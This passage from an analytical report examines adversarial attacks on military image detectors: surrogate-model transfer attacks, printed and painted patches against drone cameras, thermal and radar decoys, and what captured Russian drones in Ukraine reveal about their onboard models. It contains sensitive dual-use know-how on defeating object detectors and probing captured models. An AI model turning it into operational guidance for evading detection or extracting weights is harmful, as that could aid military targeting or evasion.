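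Their target was a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of roughly 60,000 photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and showing a single object such as a truck, ship or dog. It labelled 73 percent of unaltered images correctly. Better networks for CIFAR-10 were freely available, but the team had to train many models and chose one that was quick to train. The attacker used FGSM and could change every pixel digitally. In every case except the white-box one, the attacker first trained a surrogate. Wherever the attacker lacked a piece of information, the team assumed the attacker guessed it wrong. None of the 10,000 attack images had been used to train the target.

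| What the attacker had | Fall in the target's accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| The target's weights and architecture | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 points | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 points | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |
| Neither, with the surrogate's training images heavily blurred | 53 points | 20% |

The blurred run tested whether the strong result without inside knowledge was a fluke. It simulated an attacker whose images came from a different sensor or had a different resolution, and it lowered that attacker's result by only 2 points.

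Knowing the architecture added 6 points for an attacker who already had the training data and 3 points for one who did not. Knowing the training data added 5 points with the architecture and 2 without it. Knowing the weights as well as both of these added 2 more. These differences are small, and Zhang and colleagues give one figure per case with no spread across repeated training runs, so the order of the middle rows could easily change in a repeat. It is also unclear how much the wrong architecture differed from the target's, because their text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the surrogate 32, while a note calls the target a three-layer network.

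The figures are close together partly because the attack was so strong. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10 percent of the time, so once a target's accuracy has fallen to 18 percent, extra knowledge can't lower it much further. A weaker perturbation might have separated the cases more clearly. Suya and colleagues similarly complain that researchers across the field often compare attacks in settings so easy that nearly all of them succeed.

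Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason the attacker did so well without inside knowledge. CIFAR-10 is very uniform, so two people who train separately on different parts of it may end up with nearly the same model. If so, the attacker in the bottom rows did not know the target's training data but had very similar data.

### From small photographs to a military detector

The RAND test shows that an attacker can do serious damage to a model without its weights, architecture or training images. But the 10-point difference between the first case and the fifth is not a reliable estimate of how much this lack of knowledge would weaken an attack in war. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case, and recommend that the US Department of Defense repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

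Some of the differences between a CIFAR-10 classifier and a drone's detector make the detector harder to attack. RAND's attacker, like those in the query experiments, could alter every pixel of one fixed image, which a truck crew cannot do. RAND's attack became much less reliable when it used printed patterns on a real vehicle instead of digital images.

The two tests also count success differently. The CIFAR-10 experiment counts any wrong label, so the attacker succeeds if the model calls a truck a car. That error would not help a truck crew if the drone's software attacks both. The crew needs the score to fall below the threshold for every class on the target list, or needs the model to choose a label that is not on the list. A 55-point fall in accuracy could include many errors that are useless to the crew, and the figures do not show how many.

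Other differences may help the attacker. A crew's paint does not have to be subtle, and a military model with a short list of vehicle classes may be easier to imitate than an ImageNet classifier. Nobody can tell from CIFAR-10 results how these effects balance.

### When surrogate and target learn from different pictures

Most of the impressive transfer results come from experiments in which the surrogate and the target learned from closely related images. Bose and colleagues split one dataset at random, and RAND's blurred images still came from the same kind of collection. Li and colleagues trained their surrogates on very few images, but they attacked images from ImageNet, the same collection the targets' owners had used for training. The Clarifai test is more realistic because a company's training data are normally private, but both sides still worked with photographs of faces.

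An army may have thousands of pictures of its own trucks from the internet, parades and its own drones, while the enemy trained its classifier on combat footage shot through the enemy's cameras. Suya and colleagues sort attacks by how much data the attacker has and how closely it resembles the model owner's. They consider plentiful but only somewhat similar data perhaps the most relevant case in practice, but they found no query-free attack in the literature up to 2023 that assumed it. The related work they did find mostly used ready-made surrogates trained on other data. As expected, attacks did better when the surrogate's training data partly overlapped with the target's than when there was no overlap. One earlier study found that removing a high overlap can seriously weaken an attack.

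Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets* that attacks described as query-free still tend to assume the attacker knows the target's labels and input image size. In their setting, the attacker knows neither and must perturb any image for any model. They adapted existing transfer attacks to this setting by adjusting the loss and rescaling the images, but report that success rates were still poor.

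Their own method does better. It trains one universal surrogate on several datasets with different labels and image sizes, so that attacking this surrogate also damages the models trained on each dataset. The attacker may not know the correct label, so the usual loss is unavailable. Qin and colleagues therefore maximise the entropy of the surrogate's output,

$$-\sum_{j} d_j \log d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the probability the surrogate gives to class $j$. Entropy is highest when all classes look equally likely, so raising it removes whatever evidence the surrogate had for any answer.

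The resulting perturbations looked alike whatever the picture. When Qin and colleagues broke them down into frequencies, they found mainly three sine waves, one each for red, green and blue. They then optimised the three waves directly and report that this worked about as well as the full method, and that the same noise also affected object detectors. This favours the attacker, because it suggests that image models share some weaknesses whatever their training data. But the noise covered the whole image, at the resolution of the image file. A truck's paint can't add a wave to the road and trees around it, and the apparent spacing of any pattern on the truck changes as the drone approaches.

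The camera can widen the mismatch further. A thermal camera records heat, so a painted pattern that fools a surrogate trained on colour photographs may not show up at all if the paint is all at one temperature. A surrogate for a thermal detector needs thermal images, and the perturbation has to change how warm parts of the truck appear. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain ordinary photographs, so success rates measured on them are a very poor guide to attacks on thermal detectors, and only a slightly better guide when the target is a small truck seen from high above.

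### A prediction whose error the attacker cannot measure

Suppose the attacker has several surrogates, decent data and a perturbation that fools every surrogate. Suya and colleagues tested whether such a perturbation is ready to use against the target. They ran transfer attacks and recorded, at each step, how often the images fooled the surrogates and how often they fooled the target.

The attacks reached a 100 percent success rate on the surrogates almost at once, while their success on the target was still low. One attack, MIDI-FGSM, fooled the target less than 20 percent of the time after the usual number of steps and nearly 80 percent of the time after a much longer run. An attacker watching only the surrogates would have seen no sign of this improvement and would have stopped far too early.

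The surrogates' loss is a finer measure, because it keeps changing after the labels have flipped. In one test it would have worked tolerably well, since the loss and the target's error levelled off at roughly similar times. Against an adversarially trained target, it would have misled the attacker into thinking the attack was still improving. Success on the target peaked after about ten steps, but the surrogates' loss kept rising to the end of the run. Suya and colleagues advise against using either success or loss on the surrogates to decide when to stop, and leave finding a better measure to future research.

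Choosing among attacks is also difficult. One method did well in most of the researchers' tests, but two others did better against one hardened target. Against another, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. The researchers could rank the methods because they had access to the targets, and they stress that such a ranking is known only after the test.

A more careful attacker would hold some models out of the design work and test the finished perturbation on them. Miller and Vosoughi propose using held-out models to choose when to stop training a surrogate, since for all but one of their attacks the best epoch was the same for every target they used. Held-out models are a much better guide than the surrogate itself and can rule out many bad designs, because a perturbation that only exploits the surrogate's quirks will fail on them.

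Surrogate models predict an attack's success against the enemy's classifier only if that classifier resembles them. Using a ResNet-18 surrogate, Bose and colleagues made perturbations that caused error rates between 80.2 and 97.1 percent on five ordinary CIFAR-10 architectures. In another test with the same limit on the perturbation, a public CIFAR-10 model that had gone through adversarial training misclassified only 21.6 percent of the perturbed images, compared with 12.9 percent of the clean ones. The set-ups were not identical, but an attacker who had rehearsed on the five ordinary models would have expected an error rate of at least 80 percent on the adversarially trained model and been wrong by nearly 60 points. Rehearsing on 10,000 images would have given an estimate accurate to within about one point for ordinary models, but it would not have reduced that gap.

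The attacker can measure the success rate on its own models, $p_S$, as precisely as it likes, but this doesn't reveal the gap $p_S - p_T$, where $p_T$ is the success rate on the target. All the transfer rates quoted above come from researchers who ran the target and counted its errors. Even for the Clarifai figure, Li and colleagues built the attack without queries but then had to send the finished images to the service and check the results to learn that it worked.

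An attacker that cannot recover the enemy's software to use as a surrogate can still choose designs cautiously. Its held-out set can include hardened models, unfamiliar architectures and models trained on other people's pictures, and it can prefer the design that does best on the most resistant of these over the one with the highest average. This follows the logic of the game, with a handful of real models in place of $\mathcal{F}$. The resulting design is less likely to depend on one lucky guess about the enemy, but the crew still cannot say whether it will fool the next drone 90% of the time or 20%.

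## Field trials against one's own cameras and detectors

Almost all the surrogate experiments perturbed image files. An army that wants to hide a truck has to print or paint the design. It can test the design by putting it on one of its own trucks, filming the truck from its own drone and running its own detectors on the video. It can repeat this as often as it likes and read every score.

### What a trial can check

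A printer cannot reproduce every colour in an image file. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were on average about 46 percent less vivid than those specified. They then designed some vehicle-roof decals using colours the printer could make and others using an idealised set. In simulation, the printable decals did better against three of six models that label an image pixel by pixel and worse against two of four detectors, so it's hard to predict whether printing will help or hurt a design.

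Distance matters because it determines how much of the pattern reaches the camera. A pattern of width $L$ at distance $d$ covers

$$w = \frac{fL}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length of the lens expressed in pixels. The simulated camera that Shrestha and colleagues used had an $f$ of about 711, so a decal 2 metres wide covered 71 pixels at 20 metres, 36 at 40 metres and 24 at 60 metres. The design itself was 256 points wide. At 40 metres, each pixel therefore averaged a block of about seven by seven points, and any finer detail disappeared.

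Their simulation also varied the viewing angle and lighting. Against one of the pixel-labelling models, to which the attacker had full access, a printable decal worked on 69.1 percent of vehicles seen from nearly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, and on 3.6 percent at 50 to 63 metres. Averaged over all heights, it worked 28.9 percent of the time within 10 degrees of straight down and never beyond 60 degrees. Time of day made less difference, with success rates between 10.8 and 17.4 percent.

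A crew also needs one design for all of these views. In tests by Shrestha and colleagues, the model failed on all 24 images when each had its own printable pattern, but on only 10 when a single printable pattern was used for every vehicle and view.

A trial should include an ordinary panel of the same size, because covering part of a roof with anything can confuse a detector. In the simulation, one detector missed 5.3 percent of the vehicles carrying the adversarial decal and 4.9 percent of those carrying an ordinary one. Without this comparison, a crew would credit the pattern with an effect that almost any sheet of vinyl would have had.

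### RAND's Jeep in the desert

The RAND team that measured the value of inside knowledge on small photographs also tested printed patterns on a real vehicle. They drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of 0 to 400 feet (122 metres). Some patterns were on the Jeep and others on the ground along its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same trial in more technical detail. The drone recorded 22 video sequences, mostly at 400 feet, and the largest patterns were sheets of matte paper 4 feet (1.2 metres) square.

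The team used three Faster R-CNN detectors. They had tuned one on satellite images, one on pictures taken from aircraft and one on low-altitude drone pictures of a Humvee. None had a "Jeep" class, so the team expected a more general label such as "car". They built the patterns with complete knowledge of the detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues first inserted the patterns digitally into test images, and report that detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. They measured mean average precision, which reflects how well a detector finds objects, labels them correctly and avoids false alarms. With the larger pattern, it fell from 71 to 2 percent for the Humvee detector, from 45 to 0 percent for the aircraft-image detector, and from 5 to 2 percent for the satellite-image detector, which already performed poorly without the pattern.

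A low score on this measure doesn't always mean that the vehicle was hidden. Hartnett and colleagues also report average recall, which measures only how many of the real objects the detector found. The Humvee detector's recall fell only from 77 to 73 percent. It was still drawing boxes around the Humvee, along with many false ones. Recall also counts low-scoring boxes that a drone's software might ignore, so the pattern may have hidden the Humvee better than this figure suggests. The aircraft-image detector's recall fell much further, from 62 to 1 percent.

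The printed patterns did far worse. Zhang and colleagues say the patterns kept the detectors from locating the Jeep correctly at about 100 feet (30 metres), where the software detected two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect disappeared. Hartnett and colleagues could not find a single frame in which a pattern worked as intended. The two teams overlap, but their accounts don't fully agree. Detecting the Jeep as two objects could be an effect other than the intended one, but the technical paper concludes that the printed patterns caused no errors at all. Neither account gives a success rate for each height, so the 100-foot figure is a rough visual judgement.

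To find the cause, the team photographed the printed sheets close up with a phone. The detectors reported many objects that weren't there, so the patterns had survived printing at least moderately well. A phone picture of the Jeep with several sheets attached produced no false detections on the sheets. In a purely digital test, shrinking a pattern to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect.

The change of scale in the field was much larger than that. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a pattern 160 pixels wide would be 48 metres wide on the ground, and the team printed it about 40 times smaller. If the drone's camera had the same field of view as the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, the 4-foot sheet was about 43 pixels wide at 100 feet and 11 at 400 feet, whereas the designs were 160 or 320 pixels wide.

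A better-prepared attacker might have had more success. Designers usually vary a pattern's size, rotation and brightness at random while they optimise it, so that it doesn't depend on one exact view. The RAND team did this for only one pattern, varying only its size, and saw no improvement. They also had limited computing power and tested only one attack method.

Zhang and colleagues infer that hiding something from distant surveillance could take a pattern at least the size of a football field, which is too big for a moving vehicle. Attack drones come much closer, but that may not help a vehicle's crew much. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in 1.5 seconds, or 45 frames at 30 frames a second. A pattern that worked only within those 30 metres would take effect long after the drone had chosen its target.

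### The 3.3-second calculation

According to Zhang and colleagues, even a pattern that worked in 99 percent of frames would expose a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, the time a camera takes to record 100 frames at 30 frames a second. They suggest that a clever algorithm could track the vehicle from these detections. The 99 percent figure is hypothetical, and nothing in the trial came close to it.

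An endnote adds a second assumption, that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. The chance of at least one detection in $n$ frames is then

$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which comes to more than 99.9 percent over the 750 frames of a 25-second approach.

But frames a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, because the drone has moved only 67 centimetres and the paint and light have hardly changed. If the detector misses the truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. The table shows what happens when runs of neighbouring frames share the same outcome and the failure rate stays at 1 percent.

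| How long frames share an outcome | Separate chances in 25 seconds | At least one detection | Three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, as RAND assumed | 750 | More than 99.9% | Less than 0.1% |
| 1 second | 25 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 seconds | 5 | 5% | 5% |
| The whole approach | 1 | 1% | 1% |

In every row, the detector finds the truck in an average of 7.5 frames per approach. RAND's assumption spreads these frames thinly over all approaches, while correlation concentrates them in a few. Correlation therefore makes a good disguise more likely to survive a whole flight than the 3.3-second figure implies, but it also makes a failure more serious. Software that filters out false alarms from trees and puddles by waiting for three detections in a row would almost never react to isolated single-frame failures, but it would react to a failure that lasted a full second.

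The failure rate also changes during an approach. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, the decal usually worked up close and hardly ever from 50 metres up, so failures would come in one long stretch while the drone was still far away. A success rate averaged over frames does not show this, but an attacker running its own trial can film complete approaches and count how many the disguise survives.

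### Aerial trials published in 2026

After their simulation, Shrestha and colleagues ran a physical test on two die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from proportionally closer covers as many pixels as a full-size vehicle, so they could imitate a drone's view without flying one. They took 24 pairs of pictures, with and without the printed decal, and ran a detector they had full access to. The decal never hid the vehicle in the 21 pairs that matched heights of about 21 to 49 metres. It succeeded once, in a closer shot equivalent to a height below the range they had simulated.

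Zero successes in 21 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/21} = 13.3\%$$

which is slightly above the 12.1 percent they had found in simulation, so the test could not tell whether the printed decal was worse than the simulated one. Independence is again doubtful. Shrestha and colleagues themselves point out that repeated views of one vehicle are not independent observations, and the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as a single attempt raises the limit to about 35 percent.

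Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much better results for the attacker, using full-size cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres. They credit their table of physical results to Du and colleagues (2022), so the results may not be new evidence. The attacker knew the detector, YOLOv3, completely. One patch design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and the other was a set of 3.2-metre strips laid around the car.

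| Trial | Object and pattern | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues; Hartnett and colleagues | Jeep, sheets up to 1.2 m square | Up to 122 m | No effect above about 30 m, or none at all |
| Woo and Lee | Cars, sheet on the roof | About 40 m | Average score 20–34% of normal |
| Woo and Lee | Cars, strips around the car | About 40 m | Average score 43–75% of normal |
| Woo and Lee | Cars, sheet on the roof | About 60 m | Average score 21–75% of normal |
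| Shrestha and colleagues | Model vehicles, decal | Equivalent to 21–49 m | 0 successes in 21 pairs |

The percentages from Woo and Lee measure changes in the detector's score, not how often the pattern hid the car. If the detector normally gives a car a score of 0.9 and the software's threshold is 0.5, cutting the score to 20 percent of normal hides the car, but cutting it to 75 percent leaves it at about 0.68, and the car is still detected. An average can also combine frames in which the pattern worked with frames in which it did nothing.

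These results still conflict with the Jeep trial, where a sheet of similar size had a large effect at a greater distance. Height alone doesn't allow a fair comparison, since a longer lens or a sharper camera puts more pixels on the same sheet. Woo and Lee also describe randomly varying size, rotation and brightness when designing the patterns, which RAND mostly didn't do. Either difference could explain much of the gap, but the published figures don't show whether either does.

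In digital tests, the strips lowered the detector's scores by an average of 85.5 percent and the roof sheet by 72.6 percent, but the roof sheet was generally stronger in the physical tests outdoors. A crew that had tested only on a computer would therefore have picked the wrong design. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position relative to the car, which small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disturb, whereas the sheet moves with the vehicle.

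### Heat and radar

A disguise against a thermal camera needs its own trial. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that early attacks used light bulbs or heating films, which need a power supply and careful control, and that later ones used insulating materials instead. It argues that a practical design must work on many targets and keep working when the material bends, and that existing methods fall short of this. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists warming and cooling pastes, insulating garments, and clothes with carbon heaters. Most of this work concerns hiding people from infrared pedestrian detectors, so it offers little guidance on a truck seen from the air. A truck's engine heats up on the road and cools after parking, so a crew would have to film the truck in both states, by day and by night.

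RAND's radar test was a simulation, but it shows how quickly a trial result can go out of date. Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes that a moving sensor collects, and it works in the dark and through vegetation. A corner reflector is a cheap three-sided metal shape that sends a radar pulse straight back and appears as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle set into larger scenes, then added the calculated echo of a one-foot-wide reflector.

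Placing a reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56 percent on them. An attacker who still had the old detector would still measure 32 percent.

The team tested the retrained detector on the same kind of centred reflector it was trained on, so it might recover less fully against a different arrangement. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could cover a scene completely. They consider the tactic poor anyway, because a cluster of bright spots attracts attention and the owner might send a camera for a closer look.

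### Conditions that only the enemy knows

In all the physical aerial trials above, the attacker had the detector's weights. In war, the attacker would be testing against its own surrogate, and several other parts of the rehearsal could also be wrong.

- **The camera.** Its lens and resolution determine how many pixels the pattern covers, and its internal processing alters colour and contrast. Woo and Lee cite earlier work showing that differences between cameras can strongly affect how stable an attack is.
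- **The preprocessing.** Software often resizes a frame before the detector sees it. Woo and Lee's own set-up reduced each image to 256 by 256 pixels, and RAND's digital pattern stopped working after a reduction of about a tenth. Zhang and colleagues advise owners to analyse the same image at several sizes and combine the results, which would make such a pattern even less reliable.
- **The flight path.** The attacker can film from any direction it likes, but it cannot make the enemy's drone take the same one. A roof pattern that works from overhead may be almost invisible to a drone coming in low.

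An attacker learns more from a failed trial than from a successful one. If the pattern blurs into a few pixels at 60 metres, it will probably be useless at that distance against any enemy drone with a similar camera, whatever model the drone carries. If the pattern works, the attacker has learned only that it can work under those conditions. Repeating the trial with other lenses, image sizes and approach angles would show which of these the pattern depends on, but the attacker still wouldn't know which ones the enemy uses.

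## What captured drones reveal

A captured drone gives the attacker the enemy's camera and lens, and its computer may also hold the model and the code that prepares each frame. In a field trial, the attacker has to guess these details. The best-documented recent cases are Russian drones that came down in Ukraine. Here Ukraine is the attacker, because it wants to fool the models, and Russia is the owner.

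### From wreckage to a test

An attacker who finds a wrecked drone still has much work to do before testing a disguise on its model. The last column of the table shows how far investigators are known to have got with the Molniya drones that Russia sent against the city of Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 2026.

| Step | What it permits | Where it can fail | Zaporizhzhia drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the drone | Examining the camera and lens | The warhead destroys the computer | Done, some intact |
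| Identify the computer | Buying the same board | Someone has erased the markings | Done |
| Read the storage | Copying the files that survived | Encryption or crash damage | Done |
| Find the code and class list | Learning which objects the model looks for | The classes have numbers instead of names | Done, at least for target types |
| Recover the weights | White-box attacks | The file is missing, damaged or in a protected format | No public report |
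| Run the model | Unlimited queries | Supporting software is missing, or frames go in wrongly prepared | No public report |
| Test disguises on it | A success rate against that version | The test views differ from a real approach | No public report |

Recovering a drone in good condition takes luck, because these drones are meant to explode. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (2026) describes an unnamed institution under Ukraine's Defence Ministry where specialists take Russian weapons apart. Its specimens include a jet-powered Geran-3 that ran out of fuel and landed in sand without exploding. Air defences can also provide specimens by shooting drones down. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports the first confirmed shoot-down of an autonomous Molniya, in July 2026.

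The specialists document each drone's basic features, then dismantle it to map its internal systems. They trace components to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. The computer is often an ordinary commercial product. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* counts 705 AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems, and US companies supplied about 57 percent of the processors. Identifying a commercial computer is especially useful because an attacker can buy another board of the same type and run the recovered files on it, even if the original computer is smashed, as long as the storage survives.

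Someone who reads a captured drone's storage may find a list of classes without the model that uses them. A truck crew can learn from the list whether the drone looks for trucks, but not what score their own truck would get, with or without paint, because that depends on the model's weights.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced Russian drone that resembles a model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026, one hit a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station. Its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

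Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other strikes on the city found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the identification from the newspaper's photographs. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the module from the attack had no encryption, so they could open the terrain images the drone used to follow landmarks. They could also examine code showing which types of target the drone had learned to recognise, including propane tanks.

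These files are useful even without the weights. A city that knows the list can protect the listed objects first. The terrain images may also show the drone's route and the direction it would have approached from, which an attacker running a field trial would otherwise have to guess. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, describes the drone as "trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", though Kramer, who quotes him, doesn't give his evidence. If Kushnikov is right, an attacker building a surrogate might imitate the training data with computer-generated scenes, which would be easier than obtaining Russian combat footage.

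It is less certain which drone the files came from. The officials say they read the module from the attack, but about six drones flew in the group, and the one that killed three people exploded. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show that drone's wreckage. Tom's Hardware adds that modules from intact test drones were also unencrypted. If the target list came from another drone in the group, the conclusion about the propane tanks assumes that both carried the same software, which is reasonable for a single raid.

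The investigators also had to decide whether the model had chosen the target. The drones had no antennas, but Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the Times investigation, notes that this would not prove it. A drone can follow a preprogrammed route without a radio, although it would not need an Nvidia Jetson chip to do so. The chip is weak evidence by itself, because these drones also used their cameras to navigate. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) says that a computer about as powerful as a Raspberry Pi 4 is enough for visual navigation, so the choice of a Jetson suggests that the chip had other tasks too. The strongest evidence is the code naming the target types. A drone that only followed a route would have no use for that code, and without a radio link no person could have picked the target in flight.

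No published account describes investigators recovering the model's weights, running the model or testing a disguise on it. The weights must have been on board, since the drone could not have recognised anything without them, and the lack of encryption makes their recovery plausible. The lack of public reports is poor evidence either way. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quotes Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, who said three days before the fatal strike that the military would look for countermeasures quietly. Defenders in the city have since propped plastic sheeting around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, but no account describes anyone testing the sheeting on a captured model first.

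### What a running copy would add

With readable weights, an attacker can calculate gradients and design a perturbation directly against the enemy's model. The recovered file may not allow this, because developers often compile models for one type of chip, and gradients may be hard to obtain from a compiled model. The attacker can still run the compiled model on a board of the right type and query it for scores, as researchers do in the laboratory. The attacker can make unlimited queries this way, without needing an enemy drone to be flying overhead.

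*Square Attack* needed a mean of 197 queries per image, which would take about 7 seconds at 30 frames a second, the speed claimed for the Swedish demonstration drone. Even the 2.7 million queries needed by Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack would take about 25 hours. Both counts come from classifiers and image files, so they are only a rough guide, but they show how little time a query takes once the model is on a bench.

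Filming would be most of the work in testing a painted truck, since the board could run the 1,000 trials needed to compare ten designs in about 33 seconds. The attacker can film the truck through the drone's own camera, or another of the same model, and prepare the frames with the recovered code. That code may also contain the score threshold and show whether the drone waits for several detections in a row before it dives, which would let the attacker judge each filmed approach by the drone's own rules.

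A mistake in the set-up could make a useless disguise look effective. If the attacker feeds in frames at the wrong size or with the colour channels in the wrong order, the model may miss the truck whatever is painted on it. The attacker can check for this by filming the same truck without its disguise. If the model misses that too, the attacker can't tell from the trial whether the paint works.

Sometimes an attacker may recover a working model whose outputs have only numbers, so that a high score for "class 3" could mean a tank or a fuel tank. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, studied how much someone can learn from such a model. They consider the case in which an enemy captures a fielded model and interrogates it to recover information about its training data, a technique called model inversion. One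 version searches for an image that the model strongly associates with a given class:

$$\max_{z}\ s_k\big(G(z)\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for class $k$, and $G$ is an image generator that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a natural-looking picture. The search raises the score for an unknown class, whereas a perturbation lowers the score for the true class. It continues until the picture begins to show the features the model uses to recognize that unknown class. A separate model that handles both images and text then describes the picture and suggests a name for the class.

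Shumaker and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on ten kinds of everyday object. They scored each classifier by averaging four measures of leakage, including how often the method named the classes correctly and how well the recovered pictures helped to train a copy. VGG16 scored above 65 percent, which they class as high risk, while ResNet50 scored below 55 percent, which they class as low risk. Ten pictures per class revealed about as much as 100. The researchers also ran a more elaborate version of the method at three settings. On two graphics cards, the lightest setting took about 12 hours and the middle one about 37, so an investigation could have its first results within days.

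Some of the naming results are probably better than a real investigation would achieve. The options in the final naming test were the known class names, whereas investigators would have to write their own list of possibilities. Shumaker and colleagues also warn that current image-and-text models are worse at fine distinctions, so the method might identify a class as "tank" without establishing which type.

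The recovered pictures also give the attacker some idea of what the owner's training images looked like. This helps the attacker choose more similar images for training new surrogates, even after the captured model has gone out of service.

### Teardowns of the V2U, Shahed MS001 and S-71M

Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to four families of Russian weapons: the Molniya, the V2U drone, the Shahed MS001 (an upgraded version of an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone), and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile. The published evidence varies greatly across the four.

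Ukraine's military intelligence agency took a V2U apart in June 2025. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, the agency found a single satellite-navigation module and thought the drone probably steered by comparing its camera picture with stored terrain images. The agency seems to have inferred this from the hardware, whereas the Zaporizhzhia investigators say they opened the terrain images themselves.

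The claim about the MS001 is harder to check. Tom's Hardware bases its description on a LinkedIn post by Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, who lists a Jetson Orin among the drone's main technologies. UNITED24 Media (2025) offers some support with a photograph of a Jetson Orin from a Shahed-136 that came down in June 2025. Analysts compared that drone's vision system to a missile's seeker head, which guides the weapon in the last part of its flight. Such a seeker could home in on a target that someone else chose, so the photograph does not establish that the MS001 finds targets on its own.

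The Insider reports that on 12 August 2026 military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M, and published markings showing that the module was made in March 2025. Russia could not have fitted the module before then, but it could have loaded the software just before launch, so the manufacturing date doesn't show how old the software is.

| Weapon | Published evidence | What the accounts say about its software |
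|---|---|---|
| Molniya | Forensic examination, with photographs that Nvidia checked | Stored terrain images and code naming target types |
| V2U | Military intelligence teardown | Probable matching of camera pictures to terrain |
| Shahed MS001 | A general's LinkedIn post | Object recognition |
| S-71M | Military intelligence, with markings from the module | No details in The Insider's account |

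Because all four weapons use the same chip, Ukraine can test their files on one kind of board. But the weapons may not share a model. A Jetson can run a detector for propane tanks or one for trucks, and a disguise that fools one may not fool the other. Of the four weapons, only the Molniya has a published finding about its target classes, and none has one about its weights.

### One specimen and the fleet

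A single captured drone can be misleading, as the V2U shows. Military intelligence dismantled one that had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, and Defence Blog reports that an operator could have used that link to fly it by video. CSIS, also citing Ukrainian technical analysis, says that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication parts needed for operator control. Both can be true if Russia built more than one version, and Antena 3 reports that some V2U tests covered only last-mile targeting, in which a person has already chosen the target. An attacker who had examined only the drone with the modem might have concluded that an operator could fly any V2U remotely.

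Accounts of the Molniya's computer vary even more. Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Beskrestnov found an AI module between the camera and the radio modem of a captured Molniya, and said he did not yet understand its function. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* later described a Molniya that had no radio and carried a board identified as a FlyCore FC-202. AIN says the Molniya uses a navigation module called Susanin, built around a Raspberry Pi-class computer. The drones from Zaporizhzhia had Jetsons.

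Some of these differences may be early mistakes. When TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* covered the radio-free version in July, no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip it used. But real variety would not be surprising. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modifies attack drone Molniya into drone carrier* (2025), Beskrestnov explains that Russia relies on two basic airframes, the Shahed and the Molniya, and experiments with their functions and controls. One experimental Molniya carried smaller drones and had batteries in place of its warhead. CSIS similarly finds that Russian developers give a successful design new roles through small airframe changes and software updates. A drone's appearance is therefore a poor guide to which model it runs.

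Suppose a share $q$ of the drones run the version that the attacker captured. A disguise works against that version with probability $p_c$, which the attacker has measured, and against all the others with an average probability $p_o$, which it hasn't. The success rate against the whole fleet is

$$q\,p_c + (1-q)\,p_o$$

If $q$ is 0.5 and $p_c$ is 90 percent, the fleet-wide rate could be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent. More trials on the captured model would measure $p_c$ more precisely but would hardly narrow this range. Recovering more drones would help the attacker more, because it would improve the estimate of $q$ and might supply some of the other versions.

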